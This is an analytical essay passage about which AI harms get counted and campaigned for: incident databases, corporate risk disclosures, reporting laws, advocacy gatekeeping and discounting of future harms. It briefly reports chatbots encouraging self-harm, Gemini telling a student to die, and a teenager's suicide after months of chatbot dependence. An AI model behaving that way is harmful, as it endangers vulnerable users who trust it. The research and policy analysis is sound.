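Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database on the model of aviation safety records, which let the industry learn from each accident. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in 2026. Contributors had made 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named people accounted for 4,932 of them. Most contributors come across an article and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search in other languages. Editors then review each submission. In 2024 Agarwal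 and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. The database also had no field for the country affected, so nobody could easily check how well it covered poorer countries.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news intelligence service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because the software may treat articles about the same event as separate events if they were published more than four days apart. Others are articles about a trend that describe no particular incident.

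Because it is automated, the OECD monitor relies less on a few enthusiasts, but it relies just as much on journalists. The choice of database still affects research a great deal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

### Harms that produce no event

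The literary scholar Rob Nixon called gradual harms of this kind "slow violence" in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). He defined it as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", whose destruction is delayed and scattered across time and space. People typically do not see it as violence at all, because they usually think of violence as an event. In Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, Nixon gives the example of farm nitrates drifting down the Mississippi to the Gulf, and notes that such stories are hard to tell when the media favours spectacle.

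One accident can cause both sudden and slow harm. A gas leak at the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and journalists could report that as a disaster. But the pollution will affect the city's inhabitants for decades. According to *Rob Nixon*, a summary of Nixon's book by the Norwegian university HVL, nobody can easily settle how many people the pollution has killed or who is responsible for any particular death. A database editor would see only the leak as an incident.

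According to *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, Nixon argued that slow violence exploits the vulnerability of poor and powerless people in the Global South. Slow harms are therefore often distant in both space and time, and they lack the sudden event that might draw a reporter.

*Environmental Slow AI* (2026) applies the idea of slow violence to generative models, because the person who types a prompt never sees the resources it consumes or the waste it produces in other places and for later generations. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, argues that AI can gradually wear down the assumptions on which human rights rest, as well as violate particular rights. Even a perfect reporting system would struggle to record that kind of damage, since it has no identifiable victim on any given day.

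For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, often deepfakes, and three involved the resources needed to train and run models. They warn that harms which build up over months or years, such as global warming or a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in databases of single events. They also treat a harm's prevalence as one of two main guides to its priority. Applying that guide to uncorrected counts would give slow harms a low priority because they are rarely recorded.

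A harm that develops slowly can still enter a database if it leads to a sudden event. One of Jiao and colleagues' cases is a 14-year-old who spent months in a close relationship with a chatbot character and died by suicide in 2024. They observe that this could happen without any single message crossing a safety threshold. Reporters covered the death, but other teenagers may become just as dependent on a chatbot without any crisis that makes the news.

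Nixon's idea explains why such harms leave few records, but a lack of records is not evidence of a large hidden harm. Someone still has to measure the harm by other means, such as electricity readings or a survey of teenagers.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies often learn of a problem before journalists do, but few have to tell the public. Under US securities law, however, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must describe their material risks in public filings and may be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the company's securities.

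Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies had mentioned the kinds of AI harm that occurred. They gathered 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports before and after the harm.

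In half of those 1,900 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or afterwards. Companies added the risk type after the incident in only 99 cases, and they reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases.

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on a system), but for only 2% of social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered that type of risk. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

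The materiality rule explains much of this. A crash or a dangerous chatbot reply can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or lost customers, so investors care about it. When disinformation affects a whole society, hardly anyone can sue, and the company may lose nothing. Discrimination and privacy violations fall in between, because an identifiable victim can sometimes complain or claim compensation. Accordingly, companies never disclosed the risk type in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

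Chance does not explain the gap. Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 1% of social system harms, but when Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the figure was 29%. But they did not observe what the incidents cost, so they cannot rule out that some companies hid real financial risks.

Changes over time fit the materiality explanation less neatly. Companies failed to disclose the risk type for 85% of incidents that demeaned a social group, for example through racist output, before 2024, but for only 3% since. Disclosure of several risk types rose together after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that companies were reacting to a general surge of interest in AI and not only to particular costs. Social system harms stayed almost entirely undisclosed, as the materiality explanation predicts, at 99% before 2024 and 96% since.

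The one-half figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, 42% of incidents had no matching disclosure, and the share fell to 26% when any mention of an AI harm counted as a match. The matching was also generous, because a general sentence about a company's AI could count as disclosure. A more serious limit is that every incident in the study had already reached a database, so the results don't cover borrowers whose unfair scores nobody recorded. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no SEC-registered company, a category that excludes private firms such as OpenAI.

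One proposed remedy is double materiality, under which companies would also disclose harms that cost them nothing. Disclosure can change behaviour in some industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Another remedy is to make the harms costly to companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI.

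### Which harms the law requires companies to report

A few laws now require companies to report AI incidents whether or not investors care. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had passed reporting requirements specific to AI.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
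| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |

None of these laws gives the public a complete record. Reports required by the EU go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and the state laws do not require public disclosure. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

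The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues complain that this excludes many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard. Still, it goes further than the American state laws on discrimination. The Act generally treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so an unfair score in a poor district of Madrid could become reportable. The detection and attribution filters would still apply, because the provider would first have to learn of the problem and recognise it as a breach. If a lender used the same model only in Kenya, the Act would not apply.

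Legislators in California and New York concentrated on catastrophic risk, the harm with the fewest recorded cases. None of the laws requires an AI company to report the trauma or low pay of the people who label its data. Older industry-specific rules fill some gaps. For instance, American carmakers must report crashes that involve driver assistance, which probably helps explain why Tesla crashes are so well documented.

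### Correcting the counts

The number of recorded incidents depends on how often people report harms, how widely companies have deployed a system and how often each use causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors by estimating exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, and dividing the harm by it. They tested the method on Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. This increase alone doesn't show that chatbots became six times as dangerous, because reporting or use may also have grown.

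Using company figures and surveys, the researchers estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations that went wrong grew by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the researchers' model gave only about 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell. The estimate was also possible only because a company had published figures. For most AI harms, nobody outside the company knows how many people a system affects.

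Reporting delays and publicity also distort the counts. Newspapers may report a harm months after it happened, so recent periods look safer than they were. The model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the usual delay and adds the cases that are probably still to be reported. It also uses Google search trends to help distinguish a real increase in harm from a burst of public interest.

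Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare the same harm in two periods, because a bias that stays constant cancels out. But the method can't show whether chatbots or credit scores do more damage, since the bias differs so much between the two. It also fails if journalists suddenly become more interested in a subject.

Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate, from the overlap between lists, how many cases are missing from all of them. Suppose one database holds 60 incidents, another holds 50, and 30 appear in both. The second database contains half of the first one's cases. If it also contains half of all cases, there are about 100 in total (60 × 50 ÷ 30). The two databases together hold 80 different cases, so about 20 are missing from both. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate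 version to deaths at sea.

Correcting for missing cases can change the comparison between two groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel after the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases per 100,000 people a year among those who had deployed to the war and 0.38 among those who had not. Correction raised these rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the deployed group's relative risk from 1.5 to about 1.7. If poor or foreign victims of AI systems are also less likely to appear in lists of AI harms, raw counts will understate their relative risk in the same way.

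Capture-recapture works poorly on AI databases, however, because they draw on many of the same newspapers. If shared sources raised the overlap in the invented example from 30 cases to 45, the estimated total would fall from 100 to 67, and the estimated number of hidden cases would fall almost to zero. The method also can't find a harm that had no chance of entering either list, which is probably true of the unfair credit score.

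For harms that are too private or diffuse for news reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Where no such data exist, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a hundredfold, they give no estimate and record the case as unclassifiable, so that nobody mistakes missing data for an absence of harm.

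## How advocacy groups choose which harms to take up

A harm can go without a campaign even when the people whose job is to fight such harms know it well. Aid workers know that communities often reject children born of wartime rape, but human rights groups had paid the subject very little attention when the political scientist Charli Carpenter began studying it in the 2000s. Many AI harms are in a similar position, including the labelling work in Nairobi, which has been public knowledge since January 2023.

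Researchers who study international advocacy explain in three main ways why groups take up some harms and not others. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink stress the nature of the harm. Clifford Bob looks at the bargain between a local movement and the foreign organisations that might back it. Carpenter looks at a few organisations whose choices the rest follow. These accounts came from studies of torture, oil pollution and weapons, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

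### Bodily harm and someone to blame

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Keck and Sikkink compared campaigns from the abolition of slavery to the defence of rainforests. They argued that international networks did best on issues of bodily harm to vulnerable people and legal equality of opportunity. Campaigns against bodily harm work best when a short, clear chain of causes links the victim to someone responsible. A torturer is plainly to blame for what he does to a prisoner. Blaming a general takes one more step, but people accept it because soldiers follow orders. Activists persuaded the public that the World Bank was responsible for the damage done by projects it paid for, but had a harder time blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger in poor countries.

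The international women's movement had won only modest support for its campaigns against discrimination, but support grew quickly once activists concentrated on violence against women and presented it as a violation of human rights.

Keck and Sikkink's cases also show that bodily harm is not enough for a campaign to succeed. Missionaries and colonial officials failed to end female circumcision among the Kikuyu of Kenya in the 1920s, partly because many Kikuyu saw the effort as a colonial attack on their way of life. Children born of wartime rape are a harder case for the theory, since they are about as vulnerable and blameless as victims can be. Keck and Sikkink mostly studied issues that already had a campaign, so they could not tell how many similar harms had none.

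### What a foreign backer needs

Bob avoided part of this problem in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) by comparing movements that won foreign support with similar ones that did not. The Ogoni, a small people in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta, became famous in the 1990s, while neighbouring peoples with similar complaints stayed obscure. The Ogoni had first asked for political autonomy and a larger share of the oil money, which interested almost nobody abroad. Their spokesman, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, recalled Greenpeace telling him that the group did not work in Africa and Amnesty International asking whether anyone was dead or in jail. The movement then emphasized pollution by Shell, which suited environmental groups. Human rights groups joined after the Nigerian government began to jail and kill Ogoni people.

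Bob concludes that support goes to movements that match what a foreign organisation already does, not necessarily to those in the greatest need. An organisation has a speciality, a budget and a reputation to protect, and many movements compete for its help. Movement leaders who speak the right language, know the right people and can restate their cause in the organisation's terms have a large advantage. Distance puts victims at a disadvantage even if nobody cares less about them, because they have to persuade someone far away to speak for them.

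In *New human rights issues*, Bob describes how new rights are established in four stages. A marginalised group restates an old grievance as a rights claim, then persuades the gatekeepers of the big human rights organisations to accept it. States and international bodies adopt the new right, and national authorities finally apply it. Opponents can intervene along the way. This process depends on a group that knows it has been wronged and can organise, which rules out many victims of AI systems from the start.

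### A few organisations that decide for the rest

Carpenter began with harms that campaigners had ignored. For *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), she held focus groups with humanitarian practitioners and coded how they talked about children born of wartime rape. She later coded 18 advocacy networks and told The Observer (2015), an American student newspaper, that one reason for neglect was "the power of very specific organizations". She also followed three campaigns from 2007, according to her post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. One sought amends for civilians harmed in lawful military operations, another an end to the circumcision of infant boys, and the third a ban on autonomous weapons. She chose them before she knew which would succeed, which kept her from studying only successful campaigns.

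Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, observes that since the early 1990s campaigners have ignored at least as many weapons as they have got banned. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, report Carpenter's finding that in 2009 autonomous weapons, depleted uranium and the use of explosives in towns had no salience among disarmament groups. Carpenter attributes this to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch. Other groups join when either organization commits to an issue, and the issue usually stalls when both decline.

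In a study published in 2014, Carpenter and three colleagues used focus groups to ask practitioners how they choose issues. The practitioners named many influences, including the political climate and the skill of whoever was pitching the issue. When they judged particular issues, though, they mostly talked about the issue itself and relations among the organisations. An organisation may leave a harm alone because a partner already works on it, or because taking it up would annoy an ally.

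Researchers in this field often measure an organisation's importance by counting links to its website, but a famous organisation attracts links whether or not anyone follows its lead.

### How autonomous weapons got a campaign

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making each decision. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University with no campaigning experience, began calling for a global code of conduct on such weapons. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Carpenter, in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, dates the first warnings to 2004.

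The academics asked the big disarmament organisations for support, but Human Rights Watch and the ICRC turned them down, dismissing the subject as "too science-fiction". Richard Moyes of the British group Action on Armed Violence, who had helped run the campaign against cluster bombs, took an interest in 2008 but got little support from his colleagues. As late as spring 2011, no campaigning organisation had formally put the issue on its agenda.

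In September 2011 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed automated weapons in a speech on new technology and the laws of war. The following month the subject appeared in a planning memo at Human Rights Watch, where it circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency", as Mary Wareham of its arms division recalled. Moyes and Thomas Nash, another veteran of the cluster bomb campaign, had meanwhile set up Article 36 to work on any weapon they chose. On 5 March 2012 Article 36 became the first campaigning group to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch then began its own research.

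Seven organisations met in New York on 17 November 2012 and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that the laws of war require human judgment and that machines could not follow them. The coalition launched as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013, and by mid-May 29 organisations had joined.

Carpenter treats this as a clear case of gatekeeping, in which the ICRC's speech made the issue respectable and the Human Rights Watch report set off the rush. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen disagree, noting that Kellenberger's speech also covered cyberwarfare and drones and asked the audience to consider whether robots might reduce civilian casualties. They think Human Rights Watch acted because Article 36 had, and because it wanted a say in how campaigners would present the issue. The academics had wanted regulation,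 which would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, but the experienced campaigners wanted a ban, as they had for landmines and cluster bombs. "We don't do arms control," Wareham said in 2017. Seven of the eight groups on the steering committee had ties to the landmine campaign, either directly or through their leaders.

The October 2011 memo counts somewhat against the rivalry explanation, because it shows that Human Rights Watch was considering the subject five months before Article 36 went public. The evidence for rivalry comes mostly from the order of events and from interviews years later. But the gatekeeping explanation also has a difficulty, since the two supposed gatekeepers did not start the public call for a ban. Neither explanation depends on new evidence that the weapons had become more dangerous. The changes were in who had time for the issue and who else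 was working on it.

The harm from killer robots was still largely in the future when the groups took it up. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had relied on the perspective of victims and that "we can't do that with killer robots". Campaigners had a precedent in blinding lasers, which states had banned in 1995 before armies used them widely. They also had contacts and working habits from three earlier campaigns, so taking up an unfamiliar weapon was easier for them than it would have been for a new group.

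Joining a campaign also requires little commitment. In 2017 the website of one founding member's disarmament programme mentioned "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times and "killer robots" 28 times. Governments have conceded little. Talks at the United Nations began in 2014, and Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) complained that they had not produced even voluntary commitments. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. That month the US Department of Defense also rejected Anthropic's conditions, which ruled out using the company's products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a sign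 that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

### The three accounts applied to AI

The table gives a rough reading of how much support each account would lead one to expect for the three recurring examples.

| Account | Data work | Discrimination at home | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keck and Sikkink | High for traumatised moderators, lower for low pay | High for a wrongful arrest, lower for a skewed error rate | Low: no victims yet and no culprit |
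| Bob | High where workers are organised and the client is famous | High where a victim suits a civil rights group | None: no aggrieved group to seek backers |
| Carpenter | Depends on the big unions and rights groups | Depends on the big civil rights groups | Low until a central organisation adopts it |

All three accounts have the most trouble explaining why catastrophic risk was taken up. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and company executives signed it, and in November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. No victim had asked for help, and no established human rights organisation had taken up the issue first. People worried about the risk had built their own organisations. Carpenter's account could accommodate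 this by treating these organisations as a separate network with its own centre, but it would then need to explain where new networks come from. Keck and Sikkink's account seems to fit better if success means a mass movement rather than influence with governments. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of prominent warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public.

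Keck and Sikkink's account also seems too optimistic about how much advocacy data work attracts. The Kenyan moderators are poor, have serious psychological injuries and can blame some of the best-known companies in the world. Contractors lengthen the chain of causes, but Perrigo shortened it by naming OpenAI, much as campaigners against sweatshops named Nike in the 1990s. The moderators have gained press coverage and the support of lawyers and unions, but nothing on the scale of the landmine campaign. Perhaps psychological trauma attracts less support than a lost leg because it isn't visible in photographs.

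Bob's account better explains which data workers get help. Moderators who shared a workplace in Nairobi and had reviewed posts for Facebook could offer a union or a legal charity a familiar kind of case. Someone who labels images alone at home, for clients she can't name, has much less to offer. Robert Williams, the Detroit man whom police arrested after a false face match, also had a familiar kind of case to offer the American Civil Liberties Union. But much of the attention to discrimination began with researchers' audits rather than with victims looking for backers.

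Carpenter's theory predicts that an endorsement from one central organisation should help data workers more than many more accounts of trauma would. The global alliance of content moderators that unions launched in 2025 is a reasonable test of this. If she is right, once one large human rights group joins the alliance, others should follow.

### Who pays

Advocates concerned with catastrophic risk could bypass the established organisations partly because they had their own donors. The most important has been Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

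Funding for other harms tends to come from older foundations with wider interests. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, committed $500 million over five years to a new programme called Humanity AI. It covers democracy, education, culture, work and the economy, and security. That is about $100 million a year spread over five broad subjects, only some of which concern harms from AI. It does not look large beside the $40 million for one branch of safety research in under half a year.

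The same month, the OpenAI Foundation announced $25 billion for health and what it called AI resilience, without saying how it would split the money. Even a small share for resilience could exceed all the other funding mentioned here. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it has an obvious reason not to start with the people who labelled OpenAI's data.

These figures are announced amounts and do not show actual spending. AI companies fund a great deal of safety research themselves but do not publish comparable accounts, and government grants use different categories. Nobody seems to have totalled the funding for data work. It would probably be classed as labour rights or international development, so a count of AI funding could easily miss it.

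Scarce money also limits groups that have already taken up an issue. In 2017 Wareham said that funding for the autonomous weapons campaign "has just been dropping off". Boillot blamed the strain partly on three weapons campaigns running at once and dividing limited money and attention. At a 2018 meeting at Harvard, disarmament campaigners worried that they kept approaching the same governments and funders.

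### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners also choose harms by asking which ones will move the public to act. Trippenbach and colleagues studied this question in an online survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across about 16,000 questions.

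This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas many would mark everything as important on an ordinary rating scale. The researchers drew participants from five survey panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least between wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, with most of their support from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract puts it last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

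Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could distort its average. A mental health message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the theme averaged zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better writing might have raised the average for existential risk too.

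The scores also compare messages only with one another, so the lowest-scoring theme might still persuade many people and the highest might persuade few. The survey did not require anyone to act, for example by signing a petition. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the paper's recommendation to use jobs to mobilise people. The method also cannot show whether one message weakens another, which other researchers have tested separately.

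Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children, which they call proximate harms. They think extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about death, understand exponential growth poorly and have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. They admit they have not tested these explanations on AI. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news reports of teenagers' deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. That fits their advice, though search traffic mostly follows the news.

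They have a stake in the answer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose research is meant to find people whom campaigners can mobilise on AI. One works for Blue State, a campaigning agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want public action, and they write as people who already take extinction seriously. The low score for extinction is a little more credible because it did not favour their cause. But the whole paper argues for one strategy, in which campaigns about jobs and children are meant to build public demand for testing, audits and legal liability that would later protect people from catastrophes as well. They concede that such campaigns could stall at parental controls or age limits.

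"Proximate" here means close to an American voter. None of the six themes was data work, and discrimination could be included only under inequality. A campaign that followed the advice might well win stricter tests for chatbots, but these would not cover the people who labelled the data, just as the companies' own safety thresholds do not. For such a campaign to include them, someone would probably have to present their working conditions as a threat to American jobs, much as the Ogoni had to talk about pollution.

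## How harms that lie in the future gain or lose attention

Catastrophic risk from AI lies in the future, yet it has its own research community and donors, while data workers, who are suffering now, get very little attention. If distance in time decided attention, catastrophic risk would have a smaller following than discrimination or data work. Either distance in time affects attention less than theories of moral distance suggest, or something else outweighs it.

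### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

People often say that AI ethics deals with near-term problems and AI safety with long-term ones. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels conflate four dimensions: whether a problem comes from current or much more advanced systems (capabilities), whether its effects are immediate or far in the future (impacts), how well people understand it (certainty), and how large or severe its effects could be (extremity).

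Definitions of near-term and long-term AI issues sometimes switch from timing to capability partway through. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is far more advanced.

The table places three harms on the four dimensions. Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The placements are approximate, because each dimension is a scale and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not rate these harms.

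| Dimension | Discrimination | Data work | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | Current systems and those now in production | Mostly more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate, but can last for generations | Immediate, with trauma that can last for years | Years or decades away, and possibly permanent |
| Certainty | High where researchers have audited a system | High that it happens, low on how many people it affects | Low |
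| Extremity | Moderate to severe, for very many people | Severe for some workers | Potentially everyone |

Discrimination by current AI systems can have long-term effects. A family that a lender's software turns down this year may have no house to leave to its children in thirty years. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" have led researchers to neglect the lasting effects of current AI, including whether injustices from current algorithms could become irreversible.

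Loss of control over AI would be an extreme harm, but it is highly uncertain. Some people give more attention to a problem because it is extreme. Open Philanthropy, for example, said in 2016 that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Uncertainty can also make people less interested. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and asked "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between focusing on extreme problems and focusing on well-understood ones may be a central cause of the split between the two communities.

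The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Someone can believe a danger is fifty years away and still think people should start preparing for it now.

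A harm can also move from the distant category to the near-term one without anyone noticing. Disarmament groups once dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction, but Prunkl and Whittlestone list them among the usual examples of near-term issues.

### How a discount rate works

Economists handle distance in time by discounting, or counting a cost or benefit for less the later it comes. With a constant annual rate *r*, a harm *t* years away counts e^(−rt) times as much as the same harm today, where e is about 2.718. Over long periods, a small difference in the rate has a large effect. A harm 100 years away counts e^(−1), or about 37%, as much as the same harm today at a rate of 1%, and e^(−3), or about 5%, as much at a rate of 3%.

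| Years away | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 25 | 98% | 78% | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 200 | 82% | 14% | 0.2% |

The usual way to choose a discount rate is the Ramsey equation, *r* = δ + η*g*. The rate of pure time preference, δ, makes a harm count for less only because it happens later. In the second term, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If our descendants will be richer than we are, an extra dollar will do them less good, so this term discounts it.

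Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much to spend on preventing climate change almost entirely because they put different values into this equation. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%, which give 5%. Damage worth $100 in a century therefore counted for about $25 at Stern's rate and less than $1 at Nordhaus's.

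Much of this does not apply to an AI catastrophe. The second term applies to money, and being killed is no less bad for a rich person than for a poor one. The term also assumes that people will keep getting richer, which a catastrophe could prevent. The dispute about future deaths is mostly about δ and uncertainty.

### Counting a harm for less only because it is later

Ramsey himself called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on a weak imagination. The best-known case against it is the philosopher Derek Parfit's. His *Energy Policy and the Further Future* claims that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding gives about 300 million, which still supports his argument.

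Parfit granted that later effects often differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. They may be less likely, fall on richer people, or be cheaper to compensate for. But he wanted people to count those reasons directly, because a discount rate still applies where the reasons don't. He added that distance in space also goes together with morally important facts, since our families and fellow citizens tend to live near us, yet nobody proposes to care less about people at "n percent per yard".

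Greaves sets out two further objections. In the first, Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems plainly better, but a positive δ can rank it as worse. The second concerns the past. If δ applies to the past as well as the future, a death in 1826 was worse than the same death today. If it applies only to the future, people's judgments change as time passes, and they can foresee that they will regret choices they are about to make.

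Defenders of a positive δ usually appeal to partiality, arguing that people may, or even must, care more about some people than others. The next generation contains our children and the one after that our grandchildren, so on this view each later generation has a weaker claim on us. Mogensen observes in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that a man can care more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. The same can be true of favouring nearer generations over later ones.

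Parfit replied that the discount should level off, because hardly anyone feels closer to the fifth generation than to the sixth. He also replied that kinship does not excuse serious harm. A government that expects its nuclear tests to kill several people may not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead will be foreigners. Mogensen answers this second reply with a trolley case. Most people think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger, so special relationships do seem to affect the morality of harming. Both examples are convincing, but they support opposite conclusions. An AI company whose product could kill people everywhere is more like the government, which acts for a whole country, than like the parent.

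Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that closeness in time strengthens the duty to save people, whether or not they are kin. He imagines someone who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of a different town in seventy years. Many people he has asked would disarm the first. That choice requires discounting future deaths by only about 0.26% a year. A rate of 3% a year would mean saving the first town even if the second had 40,000 inhabitants, which probably far fewer people would accept.

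Survey results are similarly mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd argues that the answers are compatible, because people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Frederick suspected that asking for such a trade-off suggests to respondents that later lives should count for less.

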